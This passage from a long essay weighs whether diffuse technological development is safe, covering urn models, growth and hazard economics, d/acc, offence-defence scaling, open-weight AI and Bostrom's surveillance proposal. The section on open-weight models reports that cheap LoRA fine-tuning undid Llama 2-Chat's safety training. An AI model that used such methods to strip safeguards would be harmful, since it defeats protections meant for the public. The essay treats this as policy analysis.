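He then assumes that every dangerous invention has at least one antidote of its own. His main reason is that harmless inventions outnumber dangerous ones, by his estimate at least 500 million to one. This is weak support, because most harmless inventions don't protect anyone from anything. He also argues that if a civilisation with every possible technology would be stable, those technologies must include an antidote to each danger. That follows, but someone who takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously may well doubt that such a civilisation would be stable.

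The number of inventors matters because many inventors can draw several balls at once, and Tabarrok counts civilisation as safe if a danger and its antidote come out together. A small example, not Tabarrok's, shows how much this helps. An urn holds ten balls, including one danger and one antidote, and people empty it in batches of k. The danger's batch has k − 1 other places, and the antidote is equally likely to be in any of the nine remaining places, so the two arrive together with probability (k − 1)/9. Otherwise either is equally likely to come first, so the danger comes in an earlier batch than the antidote with probability (1 − (k − 1)/9)/2.

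| Balls in each batch (k) | Both arrive together | Danger arrives first | Antidote arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| 5 | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Drawing five balls at a time instead of one nearly halves the chance of facing the danger unprotected. But a civilisation may face many dangers. With twenty separate urns of this kind and batches of five, the chance that every antidote arrives before its danger is only about 0.15 per cent. That is over 1,500 times the chance with single draws, but civilisation would still almost certainly face at least one danger without protection. Wide development would then be enough only if civilisation could usually survive until the antidote arrived.

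A critic in an online discussion of Tabarrok's argument objected that discovering a technology is different from deploying it. Someone may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, whereas a protection may have to work everywhere and all the time. Tabarrok had written that people would be safe if they discovered all possible technologies at once. The critic asked readers whether they would feel confident about the following year if all eight billion people discovered every possible technology tomorrow.

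If the antidote must arrive in an earlier batch than the danger, so that people have time to use it, the chance of safety (last column of the table) falls from 50 per cent with single draws to 28 per cent with batches of five, and to zero if everything arrives at once. Changing this one assumption turns an argument for more simultaneous invention into an argument against it. The critic did not claim to know which version is closer to the truth, since far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

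Tabarrok replied that the result depends much more on relative costs. If a virus costs an attacker $5 per infection, an antidote might have to be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. He proposed to count something as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger even when both appear together. The argument about batches holds under this definition, but it becomes harder to believe that every danger has an antidote, because fewer inventions qualify. A cheap antidote can also still arrive late. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but billions of people were still waiting for a first dose of any vaccine in mid-2021.

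### Faster invention and the period of exposure

Tabarrok argues that when the danger comes first, faster progress shortens the time people spend without protection. Suppose a danger is due in 10 years and its antidote in 20. If everyone works twice as fast, the danger arrives in 5 years and the antidote in 10, so exposure shrinks from 10 years to 5. With a 5 per cent chance of disaster in each exposed year, the chance of surviving until the antidote arrives rises from 60 to 77 per cent.

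Slow deployment can reverse this result. Suppose instead that the antidote is due in year 10 and the danger in year 20, and that factories and health services need eight years to distribute the antidote however fast the research goes. At the ordinary pace, people are protected in year 18, two years before the danger arrives. If research doubles in speed, the antidote is found in year 5 and distributed by year 13, but the danger arrives in year 10, so people are exposed for three years. Faster research therefore helps when an antidote is hard to find but can do harm when it is easy to find and slow to distribute.

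A government could try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but Tabarrok doubts governments would do this accurately. Regulators who can't tell the two apart may delay protective research as well. A ban may also restrain the wrong people. Lasers could make it cheaper to enrich uranium, for power stations or for bombs. If governments banned the method, companies such as GE and Hitachi would probably obey, while North Korea might not. Tabarrok would rather let researchers, companies and donors choose what to work on, because others making different choices can then offset their mistakes. He also thinks a world government strong enough to stop every danger would probably increase the total risk.

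The critic agreed that prediction is difficult and that governments have motives besides safety, but thought people could still judge some technologies with reasonable confidence. Where they can't, they could try to learn more before speeding up development. Tabarrok's preference for individual choice is also vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because if one laboratory releases a pathogen, the others can't offset its mistake.

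### How growth changes the total risk

Economists have tried to work out the effect of speed more formally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how faster development changes the chance that humanity ever causes its own extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They start from the "hazard rate", δ, which is the probability per year of such a catastrophe. The chance of surviving until time T is

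S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(t) dt)

Cumulative risk is the hazard added up over all future time. At a constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. A long future is possible only if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough for cumulative risk to stay finite.

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Society has to pass through every level, so faster progress means fewer years at each. A stage of development that lasts 50 years at a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year adds 0.05 to cumulative risk. At double speed, it adds 0.025. If advanced technology is eventually safe enough, acceleration helps by getting people there sooner. If it never is, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration does not make it more likely. Stopping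 is the worst option, because the hazard then stays above zero for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower then, but people would largely have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of early biotechnology again.

That version gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner, who decides how much consumption society gives up for safety. Technology, A, sets the most that people could consume, and the planner lets them consume a share of it, x, between 0 and 1. The hazard rate is

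δ = c × A^α × x^β, where c is a constant, β > α > 0 and β > 1

Better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same, but the planner can reduce the danger by lowering x, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. Because β is larger than α, a society can reduce the hazard by holding its consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety.

A poor society values extra consumption highly, so the planner accepts the risk at first. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop.

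In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the hazard today is 0.1 per cent. The hazard peaks in about 25 years and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on. Even a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, by letting people skip the risk of those years. They chose several of the numbers to match common estimates or to make the curve easy to see, so the example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

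### When faster growth adds to the danger

The planner buys enough safety only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a parameter, γ, which is 1.5 in the worked example. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough and catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is below 1, faster growth can also make catastrophe come sooner.

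Acceleration can also do harm when it speeds up dangers more than protections. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast risky technology advances. The hazard at time t is (1 + t)^(k − 2), where k measures the speed of that advance. Humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever if k is 0.5, and no chance if k is 1.5. Slow vaccine distribution is a specific case of this problem.

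Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, the danger from having a technology, from transition risk, the danger from developing it. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk for as long as they exist, while the fear that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere concerned a transition risk. A commenter on an early version of the model, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, imagined that growth stopped for 1,000 years. A constant annual hazard of 0.1 per cent would give a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe in that time, but the commenter expected the hazard to drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers.

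Faster development doesn't always reduce transition risk. Suppose the annual risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the annual risk by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). If each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, ζ is 1 and speed doesn't change the total. If ζ is 2, perhaps because laboratories that hurry make more mistakes, the total doubles. If ζ is 0.5, the total falls by 29 per cent.

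Safety policy can make acceleration helpful in more of these cases, because a richer or faster-moving society may spend more on precautions that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for pathogens. Protective equipment is different because every laboratory must buy its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their treatment of transition risk is far from thorough, and that acceleration would probably add to the danger in other plausible models.

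If transition risk were the only risk, a complete halt would be safest, because nobody would reach the later experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reply in a newer version of the paper that risky technologies already exist, so stagnation isn't safe either. They conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may easily be high. That rate can still have an upper limit. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionately with the number of experiments run at once.

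How long a halt would last also matters. A participant in another discussion, *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, suggested that stagnation might be better if risk is low now but would be very high at its future peak. Tabarrok considers a simple case in which a civilisation either stagnates until a natural disaster ends it or takes an even chance between extinction and an indefinite future. He prefers the gamble because a 50% chance of an endless future is worth more than any finite one. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. With only natural risk, stagnation would then last at least 870,000 years on average, and the gamble would match it only if the survivors lasted at least twice as long. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much weight people give to the very distant future.

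The planner is the most doubtful assumption for diffuse development, because no one sets x for the whole world. In a 2020 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the early model treats policy on existential risk as a single collective decision. Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly caution in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the hazard may not decline if people cannot coordinate. Competing firms can behave very differently from a planner. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

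Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy can reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also say that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so the result supports rapid growth provided that someone can then restrain dangerous uses. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from similar models. If societies tend to put safety further ahead of growth as they get richer, safety may deserve more weight now than speeding up growth.

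### Who pays for protection

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, doubts that existing incentives produce enough protection. In his 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction*, available from the Australian Treasury, he divides technology into a stock of dangerous capability, which raises the risk of extinction, and a stock of defensive capacity, which lowers it. He argues that modern economies may be systematically better at producing dangerous capability than safeguards.

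A company can sell a more powerful AI model or a faster way to make DNA. But preventing a pandemic is a public good, so companies and countries have a reason to let others pay for it, and future generations, who would also benefit, can't pay. Voters don't often reward a government for preventing a disaster. Because such disasters are rare, nobody can estimate their probability the way insurers estimate the risk of a house fire, and governments may underestimate it.

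This limits Hayek's argument. The price of tin rises because people who need tin bid for it. Inventors get no similar price signal when the world is short of protection against a pathogen nobody has made yet. Somebody may well know how to build the protection, but they may not find a buyer.

Leigh's best evidence comes from pandemics. Despite warnings from outbreaks of SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and tests in early 2020. Meanwhile, dangerous work has become affordable. Researchers spent about $100,000 and roughly six months assembling horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered.

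Spending on safety also looks low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk as of 2020. They consider this a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and much general safety work. Leigh cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones that in some cases justify spending 1 per cent of GDP each year on reducing the risk from AI, even when future generations are given no weight.

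Other evidence in the lecture is more reassuring. The 33 known terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019 killed nine people in total. Leigh thinks a lack of capability held terrorists back, and that AI and biotechnology may be removing this obstacle. He also accepts that growth has historically made life safer by paying for sanitation, health systems and the detection of dangerous asteroids. He doesn't measure the two stocks, and it is hard to see what unit could compare a pathogen design with a vaccine factory. His claim is therefore a plausible hypothesis about incentives, with some supporting cases. He wants governments to change the mix of innovation and assess how each frontier technology affects the hazard rate, but he doesn't conclude that growth should stop.

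### Openness and dispersed power

The management scholar Chris Callaghan puts more trust in diffuse research. In *A new paradigm of knowledge management* (2016), he argues that the difficulty of combining scattered knowledge holds back innovation, including the search for drugs against resistant tuberculosis and Ebola. He suggests crowdsourced research, in which many people help solve a problem, as a possible solution. Hayek described a similar problem but looked to prices rather than organised collaboration to solve it.

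Callaghan (2018) later applied similar ideas to dangerous technologies in *Surviving a technological future*. He argues that openness in technological discovery is key to surviving the threats these technologies pose, and that technological progress requires dispersed power. He derives testable propositions from existing literature and uses them to develop theory, so his conclusions are hypotheses, much like Leigh's. His claim about power is also too strong if it means that technology cannot advance where power is concentrated, since the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. More plausibly, concentrated power makes progress narrower or harder to sustain.

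Openness is also riskier for some discoveries than for others. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that one well-meaning scientist can release dangerous technical details that nobody can take back. Even repeating or linking to details already public makes them easier to find, so the article leaves out some citations. But it also criticises scientific incentives for discouraging researchers from seeking early advice. A laboratory could show its plans to outside experts before an experiment begins, so that they might catch a mistake in time, and still keep a dangerous method unpublished.

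## Building defences where technology spreads freely

More cautious optimists accept that dangerous knowledge will often spread. They claim only that diffuse development is safe if defence takes fewer resources than attack, a comparison called the offence-defence balance. A town can let everybody study locksmithing if a $50 lock keeps out anyone without expensive tools and a week to spare. Without an affordable lock that works, the town depends on the restraint of everyone who can pick locks.

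### Buterin's d/acc

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc, a programme built on this condition. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Developers who follow it prioritise technologies that protect people over those that help people do harm, and prefer protections that don't give more power to a central authority.

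In *d/acc*, a sequel to the first essay, Buterin (2025) argues that free societies do best where defence is easy. Communities that can protect themselves easily can refuse a stronger neighbour's orders. Where they can't, he expects widespread fighting until the strongest party rules. His examples of easy defence are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia whose people long stayed out of reach of the surrounding states. He contrasts them with medieval castles, which were also good defences but helped a few lords rule everyone nearby, so easy defence supports freedom only when it is available to ordinary people.

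*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* partly supports him, with a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires large arsenals and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. Reducing a very large attack advantage to a moderate one could therefore make states worse off for a while. The model covers only armed states, not terrorists or careless laboratories.

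Buterin divides defence into four kinds:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | Solar panels and batteries that keep a town running when the grid fails |
| Biological | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, rapid tests, vaccines with published recipes |
| Cyber | Mathematical proofs that a program does what it should, and barriers that stop one hacked program from reaching others |
| Informational | Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post when people who usually disagree both find it helpful |

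The last two differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Almost everyone agrees that someone who empties a stranger's account is a thief, but people often disagree about which posts are misinformation.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 to show how these defences might work. Filters have already cleaned much of the indoor air, and pocket devices detect the virus in a single breath. About 60 per cent of people wear masks or stay home when a device warns them, and the disease dies out. This works because partial protection can end an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters prevent half of those infections and personal precautions prevent 40 per cent of the rest, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. But if each person would normally infect 15 others, as with measles, the same measures leave 4.5 and the outbreak keeps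 growing.

Buterin makes an exception for superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some writers hope that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. He worries that this balance would be unstable, and cites Ethereum, whose developers have had to work deliberately to stop any one program from dominating the network. An AI that could improve itself might pull far ahead of the others, and he thinks nothing could restore the balance once AIs were more powerful than humans.

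In 2025 he wrote that the most compelling objection to his programme is that superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years, before people have built the defences. For that case he discusses legal liability and a way to pause most industrial AI hardware, but he calls both "temporary stopgaps".

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admires the programme but doubts that people can easily sort technologies into defensive and offensive. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. A group can also let people die by withholding a vaccine, though the vaccine itself isn't an offensive technology.

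Nielsen's main concern is recipes for ruin, which are simple instructions for making civilisation-threatening technologies. Societies have often responded more strongly as a threat grew worse, as when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Nielsen sees d/acc, Buterin's programme, as a way to strengthen this response, and finds it very sensible if no recipes for ruin exist. If they do exist, he thinks the only sensible strategy is for people not to learn them. D/acc doesn't explain how to keep people from learning them, and its preference for openness could make that harder.

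### How the balance changes as both sides invest

A technology can favour attackers at one level of spending and defenders at another. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when both sides increase their spending in proportion. In two simple models, these increases help the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high.

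The first model is an invasion across a border with N places to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force, D, evenly and has D/N at each place. The attacker concentrates its force, up to a limit M at each place, beyond which more troops would only get in one another's way. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker needs more than B times their strength to break through. If it has enough troops to fill k places, the force that gets through is

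S = k × (M − B × D/N), or zero if this is negative

The second model is a search for software flaws. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, independently of each other. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed. Security researchers call these "zero-days", because the developer has had no time to fix them. The attacker can expect to have

S = A × (N − D)/N, where A and D are at most N

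The table gives the results when N is 10 in both models and the two sides invest equally. In the invasion, M is 1 and B is 2.

| Investment by each side | Force that breaks through | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides invest little, the defence has many gaps, and extra resources help the attacker exploit them. As both invest more, the defender eventually covers most of the border or finds most of the flaws, and few gaps remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. France had not extended the line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence might have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

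Software flaws fit the pattern too, but defence may not take less effort than attack until very late. A single flaw may be enough for a break-in. If a program has 100 flaws and the defender has found 50, an attacker who finds two can expect one of them to work. If the defender has found 90, the attacker has to find ten. The attacker has to find more flaws than the defender only once the defender has found 99.

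Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that other people would publicly disclose only about 6 per cent of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year, which suggests that defenders were then far from finding everything. Better search tools have the same effect as both sides investing more, so they could help attackers for some time before they help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage if tools ever find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Defenders also benefit when both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

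Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably doesn't fit the pattern. One likely reason is that only so many tanks can usefully attack one stretch of border, but a government can keep adding missiles aimed at the same city. If each missile faces one interceptor with an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, two out of ten missiles get through on average. With 100 missiles and 100 interceptors, 20 get through, so more spending by both sides leads to more destruction.

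How well biological defence works may depend on the method. Nobody could make a vaccine in advance against every possible pathogen, but an air filter works against many airborne pathogens, including ones scientists have not identified. Defences that cover many kinds of attack are more likely to stop those that narrower defences miss.

### What publishing an AI model allows

Open-weight AI models are the main current test of whether defence can keep up with a freely spreading technology. A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they largely determine what the model can do. Some companies keep the weights private and let customers send requests to their servers. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and further train the model.

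A hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patient records to an outside company, and a start-up can adapt one without asking permission. Researchers can examine how the model works, and security staff can use it to search confidential software for flaws without showing the software to an outside supplier. But Nielsen observes that very few people have the skill and resources to modify open-source software, and most use what the toolmakers give them.

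Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the developer's ways to correct it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close an account or quickly change the model. It can't do this with a copy on somebody else's computer. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users with the weights can undo that training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did so with one graphics processor and less than $200. The model then refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests on two tests.

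In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't delete copies on private computers. Releasing a safer version wouldn't have solved the problem either, because people could keep using the old one.

Defenders of publication reply that a permanent copy matters only if it helps someone do harm that they couldn't otherwise do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call this added risk the "marginal risk". Under their method, researchers start with a specific threat and assess how serious it already is without open models and what defences exist. They then assess how much risk open models add and how hard it would be to defend against, and they must state their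 assumptions.

The answers can differ greatly between threats. AI can write convincing scam emails, but email filters and browser warnings can still block the links in them. Studies of biological risk often did not compare AI models with search engines and textbooks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found good evidence that open models had worsened the problem of fake sexual images of real people.

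Small marginal risks can add up to a large one, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each make some crime 10 per cent more common, the crime ends up about 2.6 times as common, even though each release seems to add little. Developers also have to assess the marginal risk before release, when they don't yet know everything users will make the model do.

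### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should focus on resilience, which means making society better able to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose a general policy of keeping powerful models from most people. Such a policy has to work almost everywhere, and it becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. It also concentrates AI in a few companies, so a failure at one of them can affect everybody.

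Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defences should be placed where attacks happen, instead of inside the model. An email filter stops a scam whether the criminal used an open model, a closed one or no AI at all. They also point out that defenders can use the same bug-finding tools as attackers. A software company can run those tools before it releases a program, when attackers haven't yet seen the code.

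*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that some capabilities favour attack even if everyone has them. A pathogen can spread faster than people can develop and distribute a treatment. Power and water systems often run old software, which is hard to repair because operators can't easily shut the systems down. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want governments to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, partly by tracking advanced chips and protecting model weights from theft.

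For scams and most other common crimes, the case for resilience is stronger than the case for restricting the technology. People already need defences against criminals who use other tools, and a society can survive the attacks that get through while it improves those defences. Resilience is much less convincing as a response to a pathogen that could kill millions, because recovery would come too late for the victims, and even a short delay in the technology's spread could save many lives. But a government can't secure that delay by restricting only its own companies if a developer abroad soon publishes a comparable model.

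### How long defenders have

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that since January the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many tests, or about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The change is too small to show that open models are steadily falling further behind.

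Open models lag further behind on some skills than on others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly on which they were about seven months behind. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated a lag of four to seven months for two leading Chinese models on cyber tasks. That estimate is more relevant to attacks than a general index, but it covers only two models, and doing well on a test is easier than breaking into a defended network. Developers can also train models for well-known public tests, so the lag in real work may be longer.

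Past lags between closed and open models give defenders only a rough idea of how long they have. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different combined index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model had reached 60. Defenders needed to know when an open model would reach 60, and they could only estimate that from the 3.4-month lag.

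An attacker may not need the most capable model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) had judged by August, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, that recent open models could do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the closed models that had earned Anthropic large revenues.

Four months is short compared with the time that many defences have taken:

| Defence | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
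| Fixing half of a set of actively exploited software flaws | Release of the patch | Installation | About 55 days |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Publication of the virus's genetic sequence, January 2020 | First authorisations after large trials, December 2020 | 11 months |
| European Union's AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Entry into force, August 2024 | 3 years and 4 months |
| Treaty to protect the ozone layer | Scientists' warning about the chemicals, 1974 | Signing of the Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |

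The patching figure comes from Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which also found that about 8 per cent of the flaws remained open after a year. The share still open after four months would therefore have been between 8 and 50 per cent. Attackers moved much faster, and researchers detected mass exploitation after a median of five days.

Suppose defenders receive a new closed model on the day it is finished and need a month to find a flaw and write a patch. If half of the affected systems then install the patch within the usual 55 days, those systems are safe after about 85 days, roughly five weeks before a comparable open model appears. The other half take longer. Defenders lose their head start if the company rents the closed model to everyone on the first day, unless its safeguards stop attackers from using it.

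Delays in installing patches also limit the hopeful part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which an attacker can no longer use a flaw once the defender has found it. If defenders find all 100 flaws but a hospital has installed only 80 of the patches, an attacker can still use the other 20 flaws. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later a malicious program called WannaCry spread through computers that still had the flaw and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

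Vaccines and laws are even less likely to arrive within four months if work on them starts only when the danger appears. Vaccine developers aim to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen, but manufacturing and distributing billions of doses would take longer. Defences that people install beforehand, such as air filters and automatic software updates, have a better chance. Someone still has to write each update, but installing it automatically removes much of the delay after that.

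### Who pays for defence

When technological development is diffuse, nobody has to build, pay for or install defences. Nielsen thinks this is one of the fundamental problems that d/acc leaves open. Like Leigh, he thinks markets supply too little safety. He notes that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin appeals mainly to developers' values, which Nielsen doubts is enough.

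Buterin accepts that decentralisation makes the problem harder. A company has much more trouble making money from a vaccine recipe that anyone may copy than from a vaccine that only it can make. He reports that the leading projects in most of the fields he wants to speed up, including vaccines, are proprietary.

His answer is to raise and divide money for public goods without letting a central planner choose the winners. One method he helped develop is quadratic funding, in which a shared pool adds to people's donations. If donors give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

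(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A project with one donor who gives $100 receives $100. If 100 people each give $1, their project receives $10,000, of which the matching pool supplies $9,900. The formula favours projects with many donors over those with a few wealthy ones. If the pool is too small, organisers scale the payments down.

Buterin concedes that such schemes can become popularity contests. Visible applications win donations, while the obscure software they depend on may get nothing. He has since proposed "deep funding", in which jurors compare how much two projects contributed to a third, and competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of other cases. This may divide money more sensibly, but it doesn't make anyone contribute. Balvi, a fund that supports much of the biological defence work Buterin describes, began with an accidental windfall of cryptocurrency in 2021, which is a weak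 basis for protecting everyone against pandemics.

Decentralised funding is also poor at discouraging harm. After a dispute about payments to social media influencers, Buterin proposed letting donors to one quadratic funding scheme pay to reduce a project's share. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups find it much harder to respond to harmful activities than to reward good ones, and that this is one reason even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board.

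Defences can go unused even when they are free, as with software security patches, which companies rarely charge for but many organisations take months to install. A landlord who installs air filters pays for them, but the tenants and everyone they meet get most of the benefit. Governments can help by buying vaccines in advance or by requiring filters in building codes, as many already require fire alarms. These measures rely on an authority that can tax people and enforce rules, but it needn't decide which technologies people may invent.

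## The risks of putting one authority in charge

Taxes and building codes can provide defences without restricting inventors, but they would not stop someone from releasing a pathogen that kills billions. Bostrom considers secrecy, limits on materials, deterrence and more careful risk assessment, and finds that each fails against some kinds of danger. He argues that a general solution needs highly reliable preventive policing and strong global governance, both of which the semi-anarchic default condition lacks.

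### What it would take to stabilise a vulnerable world

Preventive policing deals with individuals who could build a bomb at home, and global governance deals with states that might gain by attacking first. A cheap and deadly pathogen would require both, because an attacker needs only one country where the police aren't watching. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if its reason for not monitoring its citizens is respect for their privacy. Pollution is easier to handle because it builds up slowly, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate missing a few.

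Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that constantly upload video and sound. AI software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other staff watch the officers for abuse. If this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

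Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, is preparing mass murder. If the system catches 99.9 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it flags about 8 million innocent people, about 1,000 for each plotter, and still misses eight plotters. Officers could clear many of the innocent by investigating further. But Bostrom expects that once a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

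Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build the system if they waited for a dangerous invention to appear. Building it would take years, while a blogger might turn a newly published experiment into instructions for mass destruction within days. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate the full system. A safer design might require several independent parties to approve each use, and show officials only the information they need. Bostrom leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

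He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. Stronger control at home could make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have relied on governments' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A world government might be remote and sluggish. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, because the regime could forbid the experiments that would reveal a better way.

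Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution". Bostrom reaches no overall verdict, but he does state that a general defence against inventions of this kind would need real-time surveillance of the whole world.

### How a central authority can fail

A central authority applies its mistakes everywhere. Suppose twenty governments regulate a technology independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of getting it badly wrong. If a mistake harms only the country that makes it, two countries suffer on average, and they can copy the other eighteen. A world government with the same chance of error causes the same average harm, but all countries suffer together and none is left to copy. The comparison reverses if the technology can release a contagious pathogen, because a mistake by any one of the twenty governments could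 then start an outbreak that spreads worldwide.

During China's Great Leap Forward, one government's mistakes reached most of the countryside. From 1958, Mao Zedong's officials moved peasants into communes, made them plant crops far too close together and sent many of them to make steel. Local officials, afraid to report failure, claimed record harvests, and the state took grain based on those claims. The economist Bryan Caplan puts the death toll at 30 million in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

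Caplan argues that totalitarian governments are bad at noticing disasters because anyone who warns of one sounds like a dissenter. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan therefore counts totalitarianism as a danger that makes other dangers worse, although he grants that such regimes can be effective when a task needs only brute force or mobilising resources. His explanation depends on fear as well as central power, so it may not apply to the many democracies that have strong central governments. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition.

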